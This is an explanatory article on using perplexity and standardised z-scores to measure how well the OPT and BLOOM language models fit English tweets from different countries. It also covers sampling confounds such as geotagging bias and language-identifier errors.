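# Perplexity as a measure of whose language a language model fits best

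## What perplexity measures

Perplexity is a standard score of how well a language model predicts a text. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text, and a lower perplexity means that the text was easier for it to predict. Researchers mostly use the score to compare several models on one text, but it can also compare one model's predictions across several texts. For example, researchers could use it to test whether a model predicts English posts from Leeds and Lahore equally well.

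### From next-token probabilities to perplexity

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A tokeniser splits the text into these tokens, using a vocabulary usually built by byte-pair encoding. This procedure starts from very small units and repeatedly merges pairs that often occur together, so common strings become single tokens while rare ones stay in pieces. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), the vocabulary typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, most of them complete words. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) gives the example of "building", which might be a single token, while "buildin'" takes three.

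Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one, and these probabilities sum to one. The probability of a whole text is then the product of the probabilities at each step, which Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM*, write as a formula equivalent to this:

p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T−1)

Training on billions of tokens of text adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in the text. To score a new text, a researcher runs it through the model and records the probability the model gave to each token the writer used. The model generates no text during scoring, so the context for each position is always the writer's own preceding tokens, even where the model put most of its probability on a different token.

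Minus the logarithm of a token's probability is the model's surprise at that token. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit: a token with probability 1/2 costs one bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another. Cross-entropy is the average surprise per token, and perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy:

PPL = exp( −(1/T) Σ ln p(token | preceding tokens) )

Here T is the number of tokens and the sum runs over all of them. The formula uses natural logarithms, but base 2 gives the same perplexity if the last step raises 2, rather than *e*, to the average.

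Suppose someone writes "I missed the meeting because" and continues with "the bus was late". The probabilities below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Next token | Probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| the | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| bus | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| was | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| late | 1/16 | 4 bits |

The total is 10 bits and the average is 2.5 bits, so the perplexity is 2 to the power 2.5, or about 5.7. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 5.7 equally likely tokens at each step. A model that gave probability 1 to each correct token would score 1, the minimum. A model that spread its probability evenly over BLOOM's vocabulary of 250,680 tokens would score 250,680.

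If the same example were set in Nairobi, the vehicle might be a matatu, a privately run minibus. Suppose "matatu" is also one token, but the model gives it a probability of 1/1,024 instead of the 1/4 it gave "bus", and the other probabilities stay the same. The surprise of "matatu" is then 10 bits, which raises the average to 4.5 bits and the perplexity from 5.7 to 22.6. One unexpected word quadruples the perplexity because surprise is the negative logarithm of probability, which is large for very improbable tokens.

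Over a longer text, common words weigh more than this toy case suggests. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) breaks a model's total surprise down by vocabulary entry. Frequent entries had low surprise on average, but they came up so often that 5% of the entries accounted for roughly half of the total. A gap in perplexity between two places could therefore come from a few highly surprising local words or from small differences in how people use ordinary ones, and perplexity alone can't distinguish the two.

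Perplexity also doesn't measure accuracy. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 has a perplexity of 1.1. A model that always gives it 0.4, and every other token less, has a perplexity of 2.5, even though both models would guess every token correctly.

### Bits per byte

Perplexity is an average per token, which makes it awkward for comparing models whose tokenisers split the same text differently. Bits per byte avoids the token count. It is the model's total surprise at a text, in bits, divided by the text's length in bytes, the units in which a computer stores it. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, a plain English letter or a space takes one byte. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion from cross-entropy per token, measured with natural logarithms:

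bits per byte = (number of tokens / number of bytes) × cross-entropy / ln 2

The words "the bus was late", each with the space before it, take up 17 bytes. If a model's total surprise over them is 10 bits, that is about 0.59 bits per byte. If another model's tokeniser cut "late" in two and the total surprise stayed at 10 bits, the average would drop to 2 bits per token and the perplexity to 4, although the model had predicted the text no better. Bits per byte would still be about 0.59.

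*Apples to Apples?* (2026) treats bits per byte as suitable for comparing models on the same text in one language, but not for comparing languages, because scripts use different numbers of bytes per character. A Khmer character, for example, typically takes three. More bytes lower the score even if the model's predictions are no better. Comparisons between English texts mostly avoid this problem, apart from emoji and occasional characters from other scripts.

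### Why the score serves as a measure of fit

Fit means how well a model predicts a given body of text. Perplexity measures this almost directly, since training improves next-token prediction. A researcher needs only the text and the model's probabilities to calculate it. Most other evaluations need a task, such as a set of exam questions, and people to write or check the answers. Doing that separately for the English of a hundred countries would be slow and expensive, and the questions might suit some countries better than others.

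Magnusson and colleagues make a similar case for their benchmark, Paloma, which measures how well a language model fits 546 domains of English text and code. It uses writing from known sources instead of tasks built from scratch. A linguist or sociologist can assemble a relevant collection without knowing how the models work, and can update it by gathering more text.

Researchers were using such scores to look for gaps between varieties of a language before the central study on this subject. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad benchmark, adopted bits per byte as its main language-modelling score because its models had different tokenisers. It tested them on 50,000 tweets from each of two groups, one associated with African American and one with White users, and on samples of English from ten places, including Jamaica, Kenya, India and Singapore. It did so partly because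 Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues had argued that technology that works badly on African American English risks reinforcing the stigma its speakers already face. *Byte Language Models* still uses the method, evaluating on a held-out set of 18,523 documents used during the training of OLMo 3, a recent open model. That set again includes the International Corpus of English, a collection built for comparing national varieties.

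The score means little unless the text is new to the model. A passage from the training data may look easy because the model has memorised it. For the models they trained themselves, Magnusson and colleagues searched the training data for paragraphs that matched their test text and removed every document containing one, though they did not do this for code. Someone scoring a model that others trained cannot remove these documents, and can at best choose text that is unlikely to have been in the training data.

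Document length also affects perplexity. The first tokens of a document are harder to predict because they have little or no context, and they make up much of a short post. Magnusson and colleagues compared three collections from fringe online communities and found that short, tweet-like posts from the social network Gab had high perplexities, while long concatenated threads from 4chan and from masculinist forums had lower ones. They attributed the difference mainly to length. A fair comparison of two populations by perplexity therefore requires documents of similar length.

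Perplexity also depends on how well a model fits the text exactly as it stands, including its formatting. A model that Magnusson and colleagues trained only on filtered web pages had a perplexity of 14 on one collection of academic papers and 391,171 on another, which contained large amounts of LaTeX, the markup code in which many scientists write. This gap is not evidence that the model knew the science in one collection and not in the other. Magnusson and colleagues recommend using perplexity to find out what a model is learning, but warn against treating it as a measure of what a model should learn.

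### Base models and assistants

A base model is a model trained only to predict text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions, as if the first came from a quiz. The assistants most people use are base models that have gone through post-training, which trains them to follow instructions. *Large Language Models* (2026) describes two common methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's rankings of answers to guide further training.

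BLOOM exists both as a base model and as BLOOMZ, which Le Scao and colleagues made by training the base model further on prompts covering 83 datasets and 16 kinds of task.

Post-training changes what perplexity measures. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting vs. Acting* that models trained with human feedback predict the next token of arbitrary documents less well than their base models. They propose that these models narrow the range of what they are likely to write, in effect following a hidden plan for the answer, which helps them produce a long coherent response. An assistant's high perplexity on someone's tweets might then reflect its training to write like an assistant, as well as any lack of exposure to that person's English. Base models give a cleaner measure of fit, but findings about a base model do not automatically carry over to the assistant built on it, which may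 treat its users more or less evenly than the base model's scores suggest.

### OPT, BLOOM and the question of place

OPT and BLOOM are two families of base models from 2022. Their developers released the parameters of most or all of the models, so outside researchers could compute the probabilities the models assign to any text. Models in both families are transformers that predict each token from those before it. They process at most 2,048 tokens at a time, so longer texts have to be split.

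Meta AI built OPT in sizes from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Its roughly 180 billion tokens of training text included books, news stories, web pages, Wikipedia and a large body of Reddit comments. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes the text as "predominantly English", with a small amount of other languages left in from web crawls, though people often say OPT was trained on English alone.

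BLOOM came out of BigScience, an open collaboration with more than 1,200 registered participants, and its models range from 560 million to 176 billion parameters. Its training data covers 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. English is still the largest part, at about 485 gigabytes out of 1.61 terabytes, or 30%, but that is a much smaller share than in OPT's training data. Le Scao and colleagues also report that participants picked out locally relevant websites to widen the geographic coverage of some sources, including English ones. Neither model family comes with a breakdown of its English text by the country where it was written.

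That gap is one reason to measure fit by place. In *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others*, Dunn, Adams and Tayyar Madabushi (2024) asked which populations' writing the models fit best, and which geographic and social factors predict a good fit. They scored tweets from over 900 local areas in 130 countries, using only English so that differences between languages would not be mistaken for differences between populations. They tested three of the smaller models from each family, BLOOM (560 million, 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters) and OPT (350 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion). (The paper in places gives the two larger OPT sizes as 1.7 and 3 billion, but OPT's documentation lists no such models.) They compared sizes to check whether larger models fit the world's English more evenly, and families to check whether the choice of training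 data matters. They counted equal fit as success, reasoning that comparable tweets should be about equally predictable to an adequate general model of English wherever people wrote them.

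## Local text as a stand-in for a population

Expecting a model to fit every place equally well makes sense only if the tweets are comparable. If people near one airport mostly tweeted about football and people near another mostly about flight delays, a gap in perplexity would be poor evidence that their English differed. Dunn and colleagues therefore built every sample, which they call a sub-corpus, the same way. Most places had many sub-corpora.

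### Building the sub-corpora

The study drew on a collection of public tweets with locations attached, covering about 15,000 cities. The researchers used tweets from within 25 km of an airport and took each airport to represent the metropolitan area around it. A circle with that radius covers almost 2,000 square kilometres, which is more than Greater London.

They then kept only English tweets, using two language identifiers (programs that guess a text's language). One, idNet, covers 464 languages, and the other, pacificLID, is an adaptation for Austronesian languages such as Māori. *Detecting Linguistic Diversity on Social Media* (Wong, Adams and Dunn, 2025) describes both.

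Dunn and colleagues then chose 250 common keywords, such as "know", "people", "school", "night" and "home", looking for words that were neither purely grammatical, like "the", nor purely topical, like "Biden". Each sub-corpus contains one tweet for each keyword. A place with many English tweets could fill hundreds of sub-corpora. The researchers excluded places that could not fill one.

The result was 86,186 sub-corpora averaging about 3,910 words each. That works out to nearly 16 words per tweet across about 21.5 million tweets. The last column below shows the study's average number of sub-corpora per place.

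| Region | Places | Sub-corpora | Sub-corpora per place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 173 | 20,100 | 116 |
| South Asia | 81 | 13,889 | 171 |
| North America | 96 | 11,331 | 118 |
| Oceania | 36 | 10,430 | 290 |
| Eastern Europe | 70 | 5,274 | 75 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa (excluding southern) | 67 | 5,036 | 75 |
| Southeast Asia | 83 | 4,500 | 54 |
| Central America | 63 | 4,403 | 70 |
| Southern Africa | 20 | 3,366 | 168 |
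| East Asia | 62 | 2,422 | 39 |
| Middle East | 38 | 1,929 | 51 |
| South America (excluding Brazil) | 92 | 1,237 | 13 |
| Central Asia | 38 | 1,171 | 31 |
| North Africa | 33 | 929 | 28 |
| Russia | 32 | 112 | 4 |
| Brazil | 13 | 57 | 4 |

The number of places is uncertain. The paper mostly gives it as 927, but its regional table lists a total of 974, and the rows add up to 997. The sub-corpora do add up to 86,186.

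Dunn and colleagues point out that 64% of the sub-corpora come from outside North America and Western Europe, which is unusually broad coverage for work on English, but still very uneven. Four regions supply about 65% of the samples, and an average for a city in Oceania is based on about 290 sub-corpora, compared with about four for a city in Russia or Brazil.

Each sampling step rules out another explanation for a gap in perplexity. The researchers used only one language and one platform. Using one platform keeps the register, the kind of language people use in a given setting, roughly constant, so tweets from Lagos aren't compared with newspaper articles from London. Taking one tweet per keyword prevents a single event, such as a cup final, from filling a sample.

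Pooling many tweets also reduces the influence of any one author from outside the area. *Modeling Global Syntactic Variation in English Using Dialect Classification* (Dunn, 2019) made this argument for an earlier design with about 59 tweets per sample. The argument holds when outsiders are occasional, but if half of the English tweets around an airport come from visitors, about half of every sub-corpus will too, however many tweets it contains.

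### What the keywords hold fixed

The keyword control is loose because it guarantees only 250 of roughly 3,910 words, or about 6%. The rest can be anything people wrote around those 250.

An invented tweet from Lahore complains that the smog has closed the school again, and another from Leeds is about doing the school run in the rain. Both satisfy the rule for the keyword "school", but they differ in subject, vocabulary and perhaps how often similar sentences appeared in a model's training data. Even the keyword frequencies are not strictly constant, since a tweet picked for "school" may also contain "people" or "home".

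Some of the keywords do narrow the topic. The list includes "covid", "god", "health" and "business", so every sub-corpus has at least one tweet that mentions the pandemic. But that tweet could be about a lockdown in Manila or a vaccine queue in Manchester, and could name different local politicians or hospitals. Dunn and colleagues acknowledge that their scores could reflect what a model has learned about places and other local entities, as well as about grammar and vocabulary.

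Tweet length can also vary. The recipe fixes the number of tweets in a sub-corpus but not the number of words, so tweets from one place may be 10 words long and tweets from another 20. This matters because short texts tend to have higher perplexity.

The keyword step may also favour people who spell common words conventionally, at least in one word per tweet. *Incorporating Dialectal Variability for Socially Equitable Language Identification* (Jurgens, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky, 2017) includes a Nigerian tweet that spells "night" as "nyt". A search for "night" would miss it unless the search allowed for variant spellings. Such a bias would make the samples more alike than the underlying English.

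The keywords protect well against wildly unbalanced samples, but they don't make the samples equivalent in content. We can expect each sample to have about the same perplexity only if their content is nearly equivalent.

### Whose English the tweets contain

The study could include only tweets that carried a location, and few do. Huang and Carley (2019), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Geotagging Behavior on Twitter*, collected more than 40 billion tweets from 20 million users and found location tags on 2.31% of them. About a quarter of the users had tagged at least one tweet. That share was 3% among people who tweeted mainly in Korean, 30% among those who tweeted mainly in English, and 42% among those who tweeted mainly in Indonesian. These figures don't measure how often Koreans or Indonesians tag their English tweets, but they make it risky to assume that people who share their location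 are the same sort of people everywhere.

Many location-tagged tweets also come from particular apps. In Huang and Carley's data, nearly half of the tweets with exact coordinates came through Instagram or Foursquare, an app for announcing visits to venues. Blodgett, Wei and O'Connor (2017), in *A Dataset and Classifier for Recognizing Social Media English*, annotated 10,502 geotagged tweets by hand and judged 13% to be automatically generated, such as a running app's report of a distance and a time. Dunn and colleagues mention no filter for such posts. Without one, a place with many automated posts would get a score that partly reflects an app's template.

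In *Confounds and Consequences in Geotagged Twitter Data*, Pavalanathan and Eisenstein (2015) tested how much the choice of geotagged tweets matters. In the ten largest metropolitan areas of the United States, they compared tweets that had GPS coordinates with tweets from users who had only named a city in their profile. First names suggested that the GPS group was about two years younger on average and had slightly more women (51.5% against 49.3%).

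The difference in language was larger. Non-standard words typical of a particular city appeared 3.9 times per 10,000 words in the GPS tweets and 2.6 times in the others. A collection of GPS tweets may therefore make a city's English look more distinctive than a broader collection would. If this effect is stronger in some countries than in others, it could be mistaken for a difference between their populations.

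Pavalanathan and Eisenstein also found that counties' shares of tagged tweets did not always match their populations. Manhattan had too many and Brooklyn too few, perhaps because people tweet from work or on a night out. Correcting for this barely changed the overall word statistics, which is mildly reassuring for a study that cannot match its tweets to where people live. They also noticed air-travel terms in tweets from Clayton County, where Atlanta's main airport is. This is a concern for samples centred on airports, although the terminals are a small part of each circle.

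Visitors are a bigger problem where few residents tweet in English. To estimate visitors' influence, Dunn, Coupe and Adams (2021), in *Measuring Linguistic Diversity During COVID-19*, compared tweets from March to August 2020 with tweets from the same months of 2019, assuming that pandemic travel restrictions had removed most tourists, aid workers and other short-term visitors. The share of tweets in English fell from 63% to 42% in Eritrea, from 45% to 30% in Samoa and from 30% to 24% in Mongolia.

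These drops understate the effect on a sample of only English tweets. In Eritrea, the ratio of English tweets to all others fell from about 1.71 to 0.72, a drop of 58%. If the only change was that English-writing visitors left, they would have written more than half of the country's English tweets in normal times. For Mongolia, the same calculation gives 29%. Selecting only English tweets therefore raises the share of visitors in the sample, which may help explain why the models later fitted English from Mongolia better than English from Australia.

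Other things changed in 2020 too, perhaps including how residents tweeted. To check for trends already under way, the researchers compared July to September in 2018, 2019 and 2020. Of the 58 countries whose mix of languages changed in the pandemic year, 38 had shown no significant change the year before, and another eight had changed much less. The pandemic, through travel restrictions or otherwise, therefore probably mattered in most cases, but the percentages for Eritrea and Mongolia are rough guides at best.

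Even if visitors' tweets were excluded, English tweets from a country where English is a minority language would come from a self-selected group. The 57 sub-corpora from Brazil contain about 14,000 tweets by people near 13 airports who chose to write in English, perhaps for foreign friends, customers or fans. These tweets are a reasonable sample of public English in Brazilian cities, but they are poor evidence of how well a model would serve most Brazilians.

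New Zealand's linguistic make-up could not be reconstructed from its tweets. Wong and colleagues found that Māori and Samoan, the second and third most common languages in the 2018 census, were not among the ten most common languages in tweets, where Portuguese came second. Across regions, linguistic diversity in the tweets had no clear relationship to linguistic diversity in the census. Part of the mismatch arises because the census asks which languages people can hold a conversation in, and a Māori speaker may well tweet in English.

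Dunn and colleagues accept that geotagged tweets have such confounds and do not cover the full social range of each place, but they argue that different places still represent different populations. They also cite Jack Grieve and colleagues, who reproduced known patterns of British dialect from geotagged tweets. This is good evidence that tweets reflect local language in Britain, where most residents who tweet do so in English. It is much weaker evidence that English tweets from Jakarta or São Paulo represent the language of a local community.

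### English that language identifiers discard

Language identification, when used to clean a dataset, can remove the English that a study of varieties needs. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, tested this on American tweets. A popular identifier, langid.py, classed 13.2% of the tweets they associated with African American English as non-English, against 7.6% of those they associated with white users. Twitter's own identifier showed a gap in the same direction. Only three of the 300 rejected tweets the researchers read were clearly in another language.

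Such programs typically learn from edited text like Wikipedia and news and rely on short sequences of letters. Spellings such as "iont" for "I don't" can cause them to make mistakes.

Short tweets are also harder to classify, and the two groups' tweets differ in length. *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (Blodgett and O'Connor, 2017) therefore tested four identifiers on tweets of similar length. Among tweets of five words or fewer, Twitter's identifier recognised 54% of the African American ones as English and 74% of the white ones. Above 15 words, Twitter's did slightly better on the African American tweets, and the gaps for IBM's and Microsoft's identifiers shrank to 1.6 and 0.4 percentage points. The gap for langid.py was 2.8 points among the shortest tweets and 3.6 among the longest. Still, all four recognised at least 96% of the African American tweets above 15 words.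 The tweets in the 2024 study average nearly 16 words, so few of the typical ones may have been lost. Very short tweets may have been excluded anyway. In the 2019 study, Dunn dropped everything under 50 characters because identification was unreliable below that length.

The same problem appears between countries. Even after Blodgett, Wei and O'Connor retrained langid.py on tweets, it recognised 97% of the English tweets from the United States but 83% of those from Malaysia and 76% of those from Indonesia. The last two figures are based on only 90 and 161 tweets. Jurgens and colleagues used a much larger sample of 984,000 tweets, nearly all in English, from cities in 25 countries. Two common identifiers missed more of the tweets from less developed countries. Their own identifier, trained on more varied text, improved recognition of English tweets by 24% for Nigeria and 17% for India.

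None of these tests included idNet or pacificLID, so it is unknown how much English the 2024 study wrongly discarded. Wong and colleagues found that the two programs disagreed on only 0.76% of New Zealand tweets, but this is weak evidence of accuracy, since both may reject the same unusual English.

Such losses probably make the models' fit look more equal across populations than it is. Suppose a model's surprisal is 4 bits per token on 80 of every 100 English tweets from a city, and 6 bits on the other 20, which are in a strongly local style. If all the tweets have the same number of tokens, the average is 4.4 bits and the perplexity is 21.1. If the identifier discards half of the local-style tweets, the average falls to 4.22 bits and the perplexity to 18.7. The measured gap between this city and one where every tweet has 4 bits per token, and the perplexity is 16, then shrinks from 5.1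 to 2.7.

Language identifiers also mislabel other languages as English. Jurgens and colleagues found that their own program had labelled 328 tweets in Hindi, Urdu, Tagalog, Telugu and Punjabi as English because the writers used Roman letters or mixed in English words. Such tweets would raise the perplexity of supposedly English samples from South Asia and the Philippines. Requiring two identifiers to agree would catch more of them but also discard more real English. Wrongly included tweets could therefore account for part of a poor fit to Indian English, though discarded English tweets cannot explain it.

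### Two other ways to delimit a group

The airport samples group people by where they post. TwitterAAE, the corpus that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor built for their tests, also uses the words people write. It starts with 59.2 million geolocated tweets posted in the United States in 2013. The researchers matched each tweet to its census block group, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents, and looked up the shares of Black, white, Hispanic and Asian residents. They averaged these shares over each user's tweets to get a rough demographic profile of the places the user tweeted from.

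They then fitted a statistical model with a separate word distribution for each of the four groups. The model treats every tweet as a mixture of the four, using the demographics of the author's neighbourhood as a starting guess and the tweet's wording as further evidence. A tweet from a mostly Black neighbourhood can therefore get a low African American score if its words are more typical of another group. Users who scored at least 80% for African American language, and almost nothing for the Hispanic and Asian categories, provided a corpus of 830,000 tweets. A similar procedure for white users gave 7.3 million.

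To check the result, the researchers looked for known features of African American English. Habitual "be", for example, as in "I be tripping", was about 12 times as common in the African American corpus as in the white one.

This method isolates a language variety better than sampling within a circle on a map does, but some of the difference between the groups comes from how it selects them. The African American corpus tends to exclude Black users who mostly write standard English. A perplexity gap between the two corpora is therefore evidence of poor fit to African American English, but it would probably overstate the gap for Black Twitter users as a whole. The airport samples err toward understating a gap, because they mix strongly local writing with the more standard English of other residents and visitors.

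The linguist Sidney Greenbaum proposed the International Corpus of English in 1988, and a separate team compiles the corpus for each country. The teams collect language from adults who were educated in English and who grew up in the country or moved there young, rather than relying on location tags or inference. The common design calls for about a million words in 500 texts, some 60% of them transcribed speech, with fixed numbers of conversations, lessons, letters, news reports and other kinds of text.

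These rules exclude tourists and balance the kinds of text far better than keywords can, though conversations in Kingston and Singapore will still differ in topic. But the corpus leaves out people with little formal education in English and covers only countries where English is a first language or has an established public role. It has no component for Brazil or Indonesia, where the airport samples offer at least some evidence.

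## Standardising scores so that models can be compared

Dunn and colleagues scored each of the 86,186 sub-corpora with six models, which produced about half a million perplexities. Scores from one model are fairly easy to compare because they come from the same tokeniser and parameters, but scores from different models are not. If a sub-corpus from Leeds has a perplexity of 40 under an OPT model and 30 under a BLOOM model, it doesn't follow that BLOOM fits Leeds better.

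### Why raw perplexities differ between models

Perplexity scores are hard to compare partly because perplexity is an average per token, and tokenisers differ. *On the information rate of phones, syllables and words* (2026) illustrates this with the phrase "New York". Suppose that in some body of text the only word that ever follows "New" is "York", and that one tokeniser treats "New York" as a single token while another treats it as two. A perfect model gives the phrase the same probability either way, because "York" is certain after "New".

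Suppose two models assign the same string a probability of 1/1,024, which is 10 bits of surprise. The perplexity is 1,024 if the string is one token, but only 32 if it is split into two. Real words show a similar but less extreme effect, because the rest of a familiar word is usually easy to predict once its first piece has appeared. A tokeniser that splits words into more pieces therefore tends to produce lower perplexities.

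Real models are also tied to their tokenisers, which affect what they learn. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) compared 14 models that had different tokenisers but the same architecture, apart from the parameters that store the vocabulary. Their average performance differed by up to 5 percentage points. Vocabulary size didn't explain all of this difference. The models using the BLOOM, Gemma and XGLM tokenisers ranked far apart, although all three vocabularies have around 256,000 entries.

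OPT's vocabulary has about 50,000 entries, far fewer than BLOOM's, so an untrained OPT model that spread its probability evenly would have a much lower perplexity than an untrained BLOOM model. It isn't obvious which model splits English tweets into more tokens, because BLOOM's larger vocabulary is shared among 46 languages.

Even when two models use the same tokeniser, the better one has lower perplexities almost everywhere, which also shrinks the differences between regions. Suppose a larger model's surprise is lower by 0.3 nats per token in every region. (A nat is the unit of surprise under the natural logarithm, about 1.44 bits.) Every perplexity then falls by 26%, and so does the difference between any two regions. Someone comparing raw differences would conclude that the larger model was fairer, even though its surprise had fallen by the same amount everywhere.

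### The z-score

Dunn and colleagues dealt with this by converting every perplexity to a z-score, separately for each model:

z = (PPL of the sub-corpus − the model's mean PPL) / the model's standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation are those of the model's perplexities over all sub-corpora. A sub-corpus scores 0 if its perplexity equals the model's mean, −1 if it is one standard deviation below the mean, and +1 if it is one standard deviation above. A lower score means that the sub-corpus was easier for the model to predict. If a model's mean is 40 and its standard deviation is 10, a sub-corpus with a perplexity of 30 scores −1 and one with a perplexity of 50 scores +1.

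The score for a city or country is the average of its sub-corpora's scores. Averages vary less than single scores because chance differences between sub-corpora partly cancel out. An average of −1 for a whole country is therefore much more unusual than a score of −1 for one sub-corpus.

The z-score cancels any difference between models that amounts to adding a constant to every perplexity or multiplying every perplexity by a constant. For example, the uniform saving of 0.3 nats multiplies each perplexity by 0.74, but it does the same to the mean and the standard deviation, so the z-scores don't change. Standardising also removes the model's overall level of fit. Dunn and colleagues accept this because they want to know how fit varies across populations, not how good each model is.

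### A worked example

An imaginary country has three regions, north, centre and south, with equal numbers of sub-corpora. For simplicity, all sub-corpora from a region have the same score. Model A has cross-entropies of 3.0, 3.2 and 3.4 nats per token in the north, centre and south respectively. Model B predicts every text exactly as well as A, but its tokeniser makes 25% more tokens, so its cross-entropies per token are A's divided by 1.25. Model C uses A's tokeniser and has scores that vary less between regions. Each cell of the table gives the values for the north, centre and south in that order.

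| Model | Cross-entropy | Perplexity | z-score of perplexity | z-score of log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.00, 3.20, 3.40 | 20.1, 24.5, 30.0 | −1.18, −0.08, 1.26 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| B | 2.40, 2.56, 2.72 | 11.0, 12.9, 15.2 | −1.19, −0.07, 1.26 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| C | 3.10, 3.20, 3.30 | 22.2, 24.5, 27.1 | −1.20, −0.04, 1.24 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |

Models A and B assign the same probability to every text, but their raw perplexities are far apart. The south's perplexity is 9.9 points above the north's under A and 4.2 points above it under B. After standardising, the largest difference between the two models' scores is less than 0.02.

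The small disagreement that remains comes from the exponential in the definition of perplexity. Splitting the text into 25% more tokens divides every cross-entropy by 1.25, which raises every perplexity to the power 0.8. A z-score fully cancels multiplication by a constant, but only partly cancels this change. Log-perplexity is the cross-entropy, so its mean and standard deviation are also divided by 1.25, and its z-scores agree exactly.

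Standardising removes information about the size of the gap between populations. Model C's gap between north and south is 0.2 nats, half of A's 0.4, yet the two models have identical log z-scores. A developer who had halved the disadvantage of southern writers would see no improvement in these scores. They preserve the order of the populations and their relative spacing, but the formula divides out the standard deviation, which reflects the size of the gap. The standard deviation of cross-entropy is 0.16 nats for A and 0.08 for C.

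With real data the z-score does not hide the narrowing completely, because the standard deviation also includes variation between samples from the same region. Suppose that the sub-corpora within each region have a standard deviation of 0.16 nats under both models. The log z-scores of north and south are then 1.73 apart under A and 1.10 apart under C, so the gap appears to fall by 37% instead of 50%. If the variation within regions had also halved, the z-scores would not have shown the narrowing at all.

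Standardising the scores limits what the study can show about model size. If a 2.7-billion-parameter model and a 350-million-parameter one have similar z-scores, they fit the same populations better or worse to about the same relative degree. The larger model could still have a much smaller gap, in nats or bits, between its best-fitted and worst-fitted populations. A reader would also need each model's mean and standard deviation to compare those gaps.

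### What moves the zero point

A model's z-scores are measured against its average over the study's sub-corpora, which are not representative of humanity or of the world's English speakers. Western Europe supplies 23% of the sub-corpora, while South Asia, home to about a quarter of the world's people, supplies 16%. Collecting more from South Asia and less from Western Europe would have changed every z-score.

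For model A, for example, if the south supplied half of the sub-corpora and the north and centre a quarter each, the south's z-score would fall from 1.26 to 0.92 and the north's from −1.18 to −1.46. The south would look closer to average only because it supplied more of the sub-corpora. The order of the regions wouldn't change, and the six models in the study remain comparable because they all scored the same samples. But a z-score of 0.5 in this study doesn't mean the same thing as it would in a study of other places.

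A score of zero also doesn't indicate an adequate fit, because some populations would score below zero and others above it whether the model fitted all the world's English well or badly.

Researchers can choose a different reference set. *Ask a Local* (2025), which uses several models' perplexities to find hallucinations (invented statements in a model's answer), also standardises each model's scores. But it calculates the mean and standard deviation only from the question, which it assumes contains no hallucinations, and applies them to the answer as well. It also leaves out up to five tokens at the start of the question, where perplexity is often high. A study of populations could similarly use one country's tweets as its baseline. Adding samples from elsewhere would then not change the existing scores, but every other population's score would be relative to that country.

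### The long upper tail

Perplexity can't fall below 1 but has no upper limit. Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025) point out in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* that the resulting outliers make scores hard to compare. A single extreme sample can inflate the standard deviation and push all the other z-scores closer together.

If 50 sub-corpora have a perplexity of 20 and another 50 have a perplexity of 30, the mean is 25 and the standard deviation is 5, so the two groups have standardised scores of −1 and +1. If a sample full of mislabelled text in another language, with a perplexity of 300, replaces one of the 30s, the mean rises to 27.7 and the standard deviation to 27.8. The other samples in the two groups now score −0.28 and +0.08, so the gap between them shrinks from 2 to 0.36, although the model's predictions for those 99 samples haven't changed.

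Taking logarithms first greatly reduces the effect of the same outlier, leaving the groups 1.26 apart. The z-score of perplexity was simpler, but the z-score of log-perplexity would have been safer, and it also exactly cancels a uniform difference between tokenisers.

Large samples give some protection, but how much depends on how the researcher combines the tweets. Take two tweets of equal length with cross-entropies of 3 and 5 nats. Averaging the cross-entropies and then taking the exponential gives a perplexity of 55. Averaging the two tweets' perplexities, 20 and 148, gives 84 because the harder tweet dominates. Likewise, when a city's score is the average perplexity of its sub-corpora, the few worst-fitted ones count for more than they would in an average of log-perplexities.

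### Correlations between models

Dunn and colleagues also compared their models by Pearson correlation, a measure of how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1. Standardising makes no difference to it, since the correlation is itself an average of products of z-scores:

r = (1/n) Σ z₁ × z₂

Here z₁ and z₂ are two models' z-scores for the same sample, and the sum runs over all n samples. Applying the formula to raw perplexities includes standardising them. Taking logarithms first can change the result, because the logarithm is nonlinear.

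Like a z-score, a correlation therefore can't show that one model has a narrower gap than another. The log-perplexities of models A and C, for example, have a correlation of exactly 1. The high correlations that Dunn and colleagues found between most of their models are evidence that the models favour the same places, but not that they favour them by the same amount.

A high correlation can also come from a few big differences between groups. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, re-examined a paper that had defended a new metric by reporting a correlation of 0.989 with bits per character, which is closely related to bits per byte. They recovered the 56 data points from the published chart and found that the agreement came almost entirely from larger models doing better on both metrics. When they subtracted each model size's average, the correlation fell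 to 0.057. With geographic data, a large difference between two countries could likewise produce a high correlation between two models' scores, even if those scores didn't agree on the cities within each country. Checking correlations within countries would rule this out.

### When the tokeniser treats populations differently

Standardising corrects for a tokeniser that splits all text into more tokens, but not for one that splits some populations' text into more tokens than others'. It applies the same mean and standard deviation to every sample, so a sample with a lower raw perplexity than another also has a lower z-score.

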